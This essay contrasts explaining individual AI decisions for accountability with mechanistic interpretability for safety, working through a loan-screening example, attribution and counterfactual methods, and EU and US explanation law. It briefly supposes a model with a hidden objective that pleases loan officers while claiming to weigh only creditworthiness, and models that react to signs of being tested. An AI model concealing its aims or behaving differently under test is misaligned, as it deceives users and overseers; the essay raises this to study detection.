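# Explaining AI decisions for accountability and understanding model internals for safety

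## What do "explaining a decision" and "understanding a model's internals" mean?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that give people understandable reasons for a model's outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the causal mechanisms inside it. Both fields respond to the same difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers design how a model learns but do not specify what it learns, and the result is a large set of numbers that nobody wrote or can simply read.

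The two fields have mostly served different purposes. Much of the work on explanation is meant to support accountability, meaning that someone must answer for a decision to people who can question it and impose consequences. In much of the mechanistic work, researchers are concerned with safety and want to know whether a model would deceive its users or do harm in situations that no test has covered.

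To see the difference, suppose a bank uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to screen loan applications. The model reads the form, some bank statements and a letter from the applicant, then recommends lending or refusing. A loan officer nearly always follows the recommendation. A rejected applicant asks, "Why was I refused?" Someone responsible for the model's safety asks whether it has a hidden objective, which is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not reveal when asked or tested. The model would have one if, for example, training rewarded it whenever loan officers marked a file as well handled, and it came to favour whatever pleases loan officers, but its answer, when asked, was that it weighs only creditworthiness.

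The applicant wants an account of a single output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls this local interpretability and gives a rejected loan application as an example. It defines global interpretability as knowing what patterns a model follows in general, which matters more for scientific understanding or detecting bias. The safety question is global, and a survey of past decisions can't fully answer it, because it concerns how the model tends to behave across many situations, including ones nobody has tested.

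The standard of success differs too. An explanation is useful to the applicant if she can act on it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that an explanation meant to support a challenge should rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and should offer a way to change the decision if they do. The safety investigator needs an answer that is true of the model, and it matters little whether a layperson could follow it.

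| | "Why was I refused?" | "Does this model pursue an aim it conceals?" |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The applicant, or an auditor or court that takes up her complaint | The developer's safety staff, an outside evaluator or a regulator |
| What needs explaining | One decision on one application | The model's disposition, including on inputs nobody has tried |
| What counts as success | The applicant can check the reasons, dispute them and have the decision reconsidered | The answer is true of the model, even where its outputs suggest otherwise |
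| What the answer is for | Appeal, correction, compensation | Deciding whether to release, retrain, restrict or withdraw the model |

It is possible to answer either question well without answering the other. The bank might correctly show that the model would have recommended the loan if the applicant had owed £2,000 less. She can use that information, but it doesn't show whether the model has a hidden objective. Even with proof that the model has no hidden objective, she would not know whether it had misread her income.

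### Weights and activations

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers set during training, and a large language model has billions of them. They normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so they are the same for every applicant. A network's activations are the intermediate results it computes while processing an input, so each application produces a new set. Researchers call the weights and activations together the model's internals.

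In a toy network with two inputs, an applicant's income is 4 on some scale and their debt is 3. If one unit, or neuron, has weights of 0.5 for income and −1 for debt, it computes 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 3 = −1. Many networks replace negative results with zero, in which case the unit passes 0 to the next layer. For a second applicant with the same income and a debt of 1, the unit computes 1 and passes it on. The unit's activation changes between the two applicants while its weights stay the same.

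Real language models are harder to interpret. Their inputs are numerical codes for fragments of text rather than labeled quantities such as debt, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Someone who can see every number in the network may still have no idea what it computes.

Barez and colleagues use mathematical notation to distinguish testing a model from examining its internals. They write the model as a function f<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the weights. A behavioural study examines pairs of an input x and an output f<sub>θ</sub>(x), with inputs drawn from a finite test set, while a mechanistic study examines the computation that leads from x to f<sub>θ</sub>(x). In the bank's case, the test set might hold 10,000 old applications. Two models could agree on all of them even if one relied on repayment history and the other on postcodes that happened to go with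 good repayment. They would start to disagree once the neighbourhoods changed.

The mechanistic route requires white-box access, meaning permission to inspect weights and activations. An investigator with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. The refused applicant usually has even less access, because she knows only her own input and the output she received.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

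Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about natural language processing (NLP), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confuse the two.

Their example of plausibility without guaranteed faithfulness is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then writes explanations for another model's decisions. At the bank, such a generator might learn from thousands of old refusal letters and write, "Your debts are high relative to your income," because that reason is common in such letters. The applicant may well accept it, but she would receive the same sentence even if the screening model had reacted to her postcode. An explanation can also be faithful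 and convince nobody. If the model marked her down for typing her letter in capitals, an accurate report of this would be the explanation worth having, even though it would seem absurd.

People also give explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Lipton cites hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination, and warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy their audience may, deliberately or not, build software that misleads in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting.

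Faithfulness is hard to check, and the obvious methods fail. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations does not work, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue against measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users come to trust the better-looking highlights and their performance improves, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

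Researchers have therefore relied on indirect tests, and Jacovi and Goldberg traced these to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that gives different explanations for two such models then counts as unfaithful.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes completely after a trivial edit, while the decision stays put, then fails.
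- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Researchers can then delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the decision changes.

All three are open to doubt. The first looks too strong, since two programs can sort a list identically by quite different methods. Barez and colleagues in effect deny it for neural networks when they write that models with identical behaviour may rely on radically different computations. The worry about hidden objectives depends on their being right, at least about models that behave identically on the inputs testers have tried, because if matching behaviour guaranteed matching reasoning, any model that acted like an honest one would be honest.

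Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that the field's standard for faithfulness was too strict. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, so there will always be some input on which it departs from what the model did. A critic can refute any method by finding that input. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. How to measure the degree remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

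### Where the two traditions came from

Early AI systems worked by explicit logic and could print out their steps, though these traces seldom gave users a usable explanation. The models that replaced them performed better but could not show their steps. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) formulated a programme on the problem in 2015, and research ran from 2017 to 2021, as Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) recount in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*.

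The programme was meant for end users who rely on an AI system, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its recommendations to pursue. According to Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of its interest in the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams built models and interfaces, and another worked on the psychology. The programme judged success by effects on people: their satisfaction, their mental picture of the system, their performance at a task and whether they trusted the system to the right extent. These are sensible measures of whether an explanation helps, but the punctuation example shows why they cannot also measure its faithfulness. DARPA's user is also in the position of the bank's loan officer, and the programme's framing leaves out anyone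 in the position of the applicant.

While the programme was taking shape, two papers questioned whether researchers had a clear idea of what they were looking for. In one, Lipton found that researchers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that their reasons for wanting interpretability ranged from trust to causal discovery to fairness. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output afterwards without changing the model. He also doubted that simple kinds of model are inherently transparent, since a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He observed that little published work dealt with contestability, an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered.

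In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that evaluation of interpretability largely came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They argued that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Their examples included safety, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and ethics, because a notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode. Their list therefore already included the concerns of both the refused applicant and the safety investigator, as separate cases.

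The next year, the applicant's concerns became the subject of a new conference. ACM FAccT (2018) announced a peer-reviewed meeting on the fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithmic systems, at New York University Law School on 23 and 24 February. The organisers expected more than 450 people from computer science, statistics, the social sciences, law and policy. The conference grew out of a machine learning workshop on the same themes that had run for over four years. It was first called FAT* and was renamed FAccT right after the 2020 meeting (ACM FAccT, *Sponsors and Supporters*).

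The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" entered public use in 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces it to Chris Olah and a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about circuits, which are groups of connected components in a network that together carry out a task. Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier. Scepticism about saliency maps was growing at the time. His colleagues later compared the project to reverse engineering, in which a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. Several of them joined the AI company Anthropic, and in 2021 the series moved from image models to language models.

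It attracted people from outside the study of language models, including some from outside machine learning. Many joined because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better might reduce it. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

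NLP researchers had started examining the internals of language models before them, in about 2016, and had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. Some NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing established tools, including probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the word now has four meanings, two technical and two cultural:

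- In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it identifies causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations that explain how input becomes output.
- In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals qualifies.
- In the narrow cultural sense, the label covers whatever comes out of the mechanistic interpretability community.
- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all research on interpreting AI models, and language models especially.

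Suppose a researcher finds that a pattern of activations in the bank's model tends to appear when an applicant has large debts. This finding is mechanistic in the broad technical sense. To meet the narrow technical sense, the researcher would also have to show that altering the pattern changes the model's recommendation. Whether the finding is mechanistic in the cultural senses depends on who did the work and where they learned to do it.

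Saphra and Wiegreffe have good evidence that the cultural senses are real. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, the researcher Neel Nanda avoided a strict technical definition and said that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another, as mechanistic, but excluded a well-known paper that used it. Even gradient-based attribution, the family of methods used to make the saliency maps that Olah had wanted to leave behind, has returned as a standard tool. Meanwhile, the money and attention around the label have led many established NLP researchers to adopt it.

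The survey by Barez, Saphra and colleagues returns to something close to the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic". It requires mechanistic work to engage with internals and to support causal claims through interventions. Research on explaining decisions and research on understanding internals share people and ideas. For example, Wiegreffe co-wrote a 2019 paper on whether attention, a component of language models, can serve as an explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg drew on it for their account of faithfulness.

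The methods also overlap. Feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output, could tell the bank's applicant which lines of her form counted against her. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can apply the same technique to a network's internal layers, where an investigator might use it to look for components that respond to signs that the model is being tested.

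## What can a person do with an explanation of a decision about them?

An applicant who is refused a bank loan may want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these three aims for explanations and argued that none of them requires an account of the model's internal logic. Researchers call the third aim recourse. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that someone seeking recourse accepts the original decision as sound and tries to change a future one, while someone contesting it suspects an error and wants the original decision changed. Contesting also puts the applicant in conflict with the bank, which may prefer that the applicant not find the error.

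### Three explanations of one refusal

A model far simpler than the bank's language model makes the main methods easy to compare. Suppose the bank computes a score from income and debt, both in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.04 × debt

The bank lends if the score reaches 1.0. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so the bank refuses her.

The first two methods are forms of feature attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It needs only black-box access. The bank would generate many slightly altered copies of her application, with incomes between 28 and 32, say, and debts between 18 and 22. It would score each copy with the model and fit a straight-line formula to the scores. The explanation is that formula's coefficients, here 0.05 for income and −0.04 for debt,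 so an extra £1,000 of income would add 0.05 to her score. The fit is perfect because the bank's own formula is also a straight-line one. For a neural network, LIME gives only an approximation, and only for applications close to hers.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The calculation starts from a baseline, such as the average applicant, and replaces its values with hers one at a time. If the average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, the starting score is 1.4. Changing the income to 30 lowers it to 0.9, and then changing the debt to 20 lowers it to 0.7. If debt is changed first, the score goes from 1.4 to 1.2 to 0.7. Either way, income contributes −0.5 and debt −0.2, which together account for the whole gap between her score and the average applicant's. If the effect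 of debt depended on income, the two orders would give different contributions, and SHAP would average them.

A counterfactual explanation compares her with the approval threshold instead. An income of 36 would bring her score to 1.0, and so would a debt of 12.5. Countless mixtures would also do, such as an income of 33 with a debt of 16.25. Wachter and colleagues choose among them by optimisation. In training, a developer holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. They hold the weights w fixed and adjust the data, looking for the altered application x′ that solves

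min<sub>x′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ(f<sub>w</sub>(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her real application, x′ is the altered one, f<sub>w</sub>(x′) is the altered application's score and y′ is the target score, 1.0. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises differences from her real data. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. A program solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

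For the distance d, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

where the sum runs over the features k. MAD<sub>k</sub>, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value for feature k and the median value in the data. Dividing by it makes a change cheap when people vary widely on that feature. Adding up absolute differences, as opposed to squared ones, also favours answers that alter only one or two features, which are easier to read.

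If the MAD is 10 for income and 5 for debt, raising her income by 6 counts as a change of 0.6, and cutting her debt by 7.5 counts as 1.5. With λ at 1, the search changes nothing in her application, because the penalty for missing the target is only 0.3² = 0.09. With λ at 100, it returns an income of 35.8 and a score of 0.99, and larger values bring the income to 36. If the two MADs were swapped, the changes would count as 1.2 and 0.75, and the explanation would be based on cutting her debt instead, even though her finances and the scoring formula were the same.

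| Method | Answer for this applicant | What it compares her with |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.05, and each extra £1,000 of debt takes away 0.04 | Slightly different applications |
| SHAP | Income contributes −0.5 and debt −0.2 | The average applicant |
| Counterfactual | An income of £36,000, or a debt of £12,500, would have been enough | The approval threshold |

### Advice for next time

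The counterfactual looks the most useful of these to someone who plans to apply again, because it gives her an amount to aim for. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that such advice works only under assumptions that are easy to overlook and seldom justified.

One assumption is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. To raise her income, the applicant might change jobs, work longer hours or wait for a pay rise. If the bank's model also rewarded long service with one employer, a new job would raise her income but reset her length of service, so she could earn the extra £6,000 and still be rejected. Waiting for a pay rise would improve both, and she might then need less than £6,000. If the explanation mentioned only income, she would not know that changing jobs could count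 against her.

The advice also depends on how a lender weighs different things, such as income and time in a job, against each other. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, one lender's data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, while a competitor's data put the figure at $10,000, so the two could advise the same applicant differently. The applicant cares about the money, time and effort each change would take, and whether it fits the rest of her life. If she wants to leave for a job with better health insurance, she has a good reason to ignore advice to stay longer in her current one. A lender could tailor its advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but it would then have to pry into her life to respect her choices. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox.

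She also cannot count on the model behaving as the advice implies. Lenders retrain their models, and by the time she earns £36,000 that may no longer be enough. Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the bank would have to honour even if its model had changed. A model may also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who exceeds the target is worse off. Loan decisions also set an interest rate. Without outside rules, the lender decides which rate to explain and may choose the one that earns it the most.

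Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal links between features out of their counterfactual method, partly because one use of a counterfactual is to help a person check her data for mistakes. A clerical error in her recorded debt does not alter her recorded income, so the two can sensibly be treated as independent for this purpose. I find this a convincing defence of using counterfactuals to check a file, but it does not justify using them as advice about what a person should change in her life.

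### Grounds for an appeal

Suppose the applicant has repaid £8,000 of her debt and the bank's record is out of date. Her true debt is £12,000, so her score should have been 1.5 − 0.48 = 1.02 and the bank should have lent to her. She will see the mistake at once if the bank writes that a debt of £12,500 would have been enough, but not if it writes that an income of £36,000 would have been enough, which is also true. LIME's coefficients would not help her either, and the SHAP figure for debt might make her suspicious only if she knew the average debt.

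Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank rejects a mortgage application because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. Such errors can turn up anywhere, so nobody can know in advance which counterfactual will expose one. Showing the applicant her record and asking whether it is right would be simpler and more reliable.

Suppose instead that the data are correct but the rule is unfair. Perhaps she borrowed to train for a better-paid profession, and the formula treats this debt like any other. All three explanations describe the formula accurately, but none gives a reason for counting every kind of debt equally or for setting the threshold at 1.0. Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that people need their own intuitions about what makes sense to get from describing a decision to justifying it. For instance, if LIME showed that asking for a larger loan raised the chance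 of approval, most people would suspect a flaw in the model.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) tested this idea with formal proofs in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They judge a loan decision by the bank's own standard. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with data x will repay, and let τ be the threshold above which the bank is willing to lend. Given x, the correct decision is to lend when p(x) > τ. The bank does not know p, so it estimates it with a model, using data on file that may contain errors. The applicant has grounds for reversal if the bank's decision differs from the correct one.

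A clash between an explanation and a sound intuition does not by itself prove that a refusal was wrong. One such intuition is that very similar people should receive the same decision. In the worked case, the bank would approve someone with a debt of 20 and an income of 36, but refuse someone with the same debt and an income of 35.9. If the intuition applies, one of these decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. The intuition also does not always apply. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical applicants aged 17 and 18, only one of whom can legally take out a loan.

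The odd LIME result about larger loans proves even less. If the intuition is correct and LIME fits the model closely, the result shows only that the model's estimate is wrong for some application near hers. A similar limit provably applies to Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which a model's decision stays the same for nearly all similar applications. Most models are wrong somewhere, so evidence of a nearby error does not show that the bank should reverse this refusal.

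That conclusion depends on what an appeal requires. Freiesleben and colleagues ask for evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review. By the lower standard, the LIME result could be useful, because a reviewer who followed it up might find a mistake in her case.

### Discrimination and the choice of explanation

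Explanations can be more useful to someone who suspects discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. They then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. Their first attempt used a cruder measure of distance and produced nonsense, including fractional values for race and grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The results became readable after they restricted race to its two recorded values and rescaled the distances. One Black student would have received an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28.

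Such a result is evidence that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that omits race is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the factors on which a decision depends. They also think large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to uncover systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

Explanations meant to offer recourse make decisions harder to contest. A lender that wants to give useful advice will mention things an applicant can change and leave out her race, sex and age, which are the features she would need to hear about to contest the decision. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual may also lead her to believe the outcome was within her control when it largely depended on something she could never change.

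Unlike counterfactuals, the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give are supposed to identify what counted most against the applicant. They also leave lenders some choice, because official guidance suggests comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. In the worked case, income is the main reason for refusal when the applicant is compared with the average applicant. But if the people who only just passed had an average income of 32 and an average debt of 15, the contributions would be −0.1 for income and −0.2 for debt, making debt the main reason.

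Huang and Grote argue that an applicant should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reveals an improper influence, even if it is not the smallest change. Finding all of them requires testing attributes in combination, because a model might reject a candidate who would have succeeded as a white man, although changing only race or only sex would have made no difference. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The decision-maker also has an incentive to choose the explanations least likely to cause it trouble, a practice that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

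Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests in hiring. Knowing that a better test result would have won him an interview would have helped him, but he would still have needed to show that his illness lowered the result and that it had little bearing on his ability to do the job.

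### Evidence beyond explanations

Leonelli (2026) objects more broadly in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This is a fair worry about LIME when the model is complex, and later tests of attribution methods are relevant to it. The objection applies less to counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can run the altered application through it and see whether the decision changes.

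Leonelli's remedy is to place a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of variables and the probabilities connecting them, between the language model and the decision. An applicant could then dispute a particular variable or connection. Leonelli makes this proposal in a position paper and treats translating free text into the network's variables as an unsolved problem. Such transparency also does not, by itself, reveal errors in the input data. The two-number formula in the worked case is completely open to inspection, but a person who knew it would still not know that the bank had recorded her debt wrongly.

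Freiesleben and colleagues instead propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Suppose the bank trained 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random starting values, and 70 refused the applicant while 30 approved her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models got it wrong.
- **Wrong data.** The applicant sees what the bank has on file and may run a limited number of altered applications through the model. With her true debt of 12 in place of 20, she could show that the bank's own formula would have approved her.
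- **Evidence that the model never considered.** She might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. A student whom a school accuses of cheating might produce handwritten notes and early drafts.

Wrong data seems to me the strongest of the three, because a bank could reject it only by doubting its own model. Disagreement among models is weaker, because the 30 per cent figure is a lower bound on the error rate of a model picked at random and doesn't establish that this applicant's refusal was an error. It does show that the refusal depended partly on chance, which she could reasonably raise in an appeal.

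Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering new evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions are the best possible in each case. A real bank can't make such predictions from a job contract if its model wasn't built to process one. The applicant would have to persuade someone that the contract matters, so the appeal would become a negotiation.

The 2026 papers rely on proofs, hypothetical cases and a few real ones. None of them measures whether applicants contest decisions more successfully when they receive an explanation or any of this other evidence.

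### The case for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh published an influential defence of a right to explanation in 2022. As Huang and Grote present it, the right rests on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", and being able to contest decisions is central to that interest. Someone who knows why a bank turned her down can correct a mistake or object to an improper reason. She can also plan around the bank's rules instead of guessing at them.

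Taylor, and Karlan and Kugelberg, object that this would demand far more transparency from institutions than people expect from service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice. On this view, institutions could become worse if algorithms are held to a higher standard than human officials. Taylor also doubts that the explanations capture what made the difference to a decision, and Grote and Paulo think that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret them.

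Critics of the right to an explanation propose alternatives that shift the burden away from the person affected. Taylor would assess a model's effects on society. Grote and Paulo would have independent bodies establish that the model is safe, much as regulators do for medicines. Karlan and Kugelberg would reject the right altogether.

Huang and Grote reply that these approaches leave the individual with nothing to do. Their example is a man whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The model has learned a real pattern, since vegan diets often contain little iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. An independent body could correctly certify that the model is right 95 per cent of the time, but he needs to show that he is probably among the other 5 per cent. He can do that if he learns that the prediction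 depended on his diet.

The example also supports the critics, because he could make the argument only if he understood the link between diet, iron and his condition. Huang and Grote accept this, and propose letting people ask a model several questions of their own with the help of a case worker who knows the law, the field and the statistics. Grote co-wrote the earlier criticism, and the case worker would in effect supply the expertise he thought ordinary people lacked.

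This would make explanations much more burdensome to provide than their advocates once hoped. Each answer also reveals something about the model. Three well-chosen questions would be enough to reconstruct a scoring formula as simple as the one in the worked case, and applicants with the most resources would be best placed to exploit what they learned. Huang and Grote accept a limit on the number of questions, although it will leave some people without the answer they needed. They do not try to settle how much of a burden is tolerable.

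## What explanations does the law require?

Lenders in the European Union and the United States must already give refused applicants some explanation, even though philosophers still dispute whether there is a general right to one. The European duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. The American duties come from a federal credit law of 1974 and, less securely, from an act that Colorado passed in 2024.

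### Data protection law in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

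Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation that controls personal data to tell people that it makes such decisions, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the likely consequences. Article 13 covers data that people supply themselves, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere. Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information later, for instance after a refusal.

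The word "explanation" appears in none of these articles, only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2016 that the GDPR therefore did not give people a right to have a particular decision explained. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since settled much of the argument.

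The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. But the court observed that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (quoted by the barristers' chambers Cloisters in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score was produced and the agency denied having made a decision.

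That ruling did not determine how much an applicant may learn about the logic, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, suggested very good credit, but the profile the phone company relied on treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

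An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. He also wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The CJEU instead held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company must explain the processing even if it is complex.

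However, the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and the company would still choose which counterfactual to give. The CJEU deals with wrong data separately. Under the opening words of Article 15, a person can obtain her personal data and check it for errors, so she doesn't have to rely on the company's choice of counterfactual to find them.

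The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet's claim of equal weighting was easy to understand, but if the Vienna court was right about the facts, it did not account for the assessment that led to CK being refused a contract. The CJEU held that, if so, the company had to explain the difference between the two results.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A regulator may therefore learn much more about a scoring system than the scored person does.

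CK's case also shows how long it can take to enforce these rights. An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and that decision became final, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The word "solely" leaves a gap in the GDPR. A bank whose staff seriously reconsider each recommendation can say its decisions are not solely automated, even if the model influences all of them. Since 2016, French public bodies have had to explain decisions they make with an algorithm's help, with some exceptions, but the GDPR has no equivalent requirement.

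Article 86 of the AI Act covers much of this gap. It applies when an organisation using an AI system (a "deployer") bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so people refused by a fully automated decision still rely mainly on the GDPR.

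It is harder to say when anyone will be able to use Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Omnibus does not amend Article 86, so that article began to apply on the Act's general date of 2 August 2026.

But the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Section 1 contains Article 6, which makes those systems high-risk and exempts some of them. Until Article 6 applies, there is no legal basis for calling the bank's model high-risk, so Article 86 seems not to cover it. An applicant could argue that it is enough for the system to be listed in Annex III. That argument looks weak because Annex III refers back to Article 6, though a court could still accept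 it. The postponed sections also contain the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using such a system on them, so the applicant might not know that there was anything to ask about.

Many applicants may still have no right to an explanation after December 2027. The European Parliament and Council also rewrote a transitional rule, under which the Act covers operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the new date. Operators include deployers, so, read literally, the rule would let a bank keep using a system from 2026 and owe no explanation under Article 86 in 2029. A system counts as older if the first unit of its type and model reached the market before the new date, so even a bank that bought the system later could benefit. Replacing the underlying language model would presumably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether giving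 the same model new instructions would. Public authorities have a firm deadline of 2 August 2030.

The consequences of breaching Article 86 of the AI Act are less certain than those of breaching the GDPR. The Act sets maximum fines for specific duties, but Article 86 is not among them. Member states must provide effective penalties for other infringements, and they decide the amount.

### Credit notices in the United States

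The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant, however the lender reached its decision. The lender must normally do this within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

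The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal one because it sounds odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against her, the lender has to mention it in the notice, even if she can't see the connection with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against her. For example, "length of residence" is acceptable, although it doesn't tell her whether she had moved too recently or what length would have been enough.

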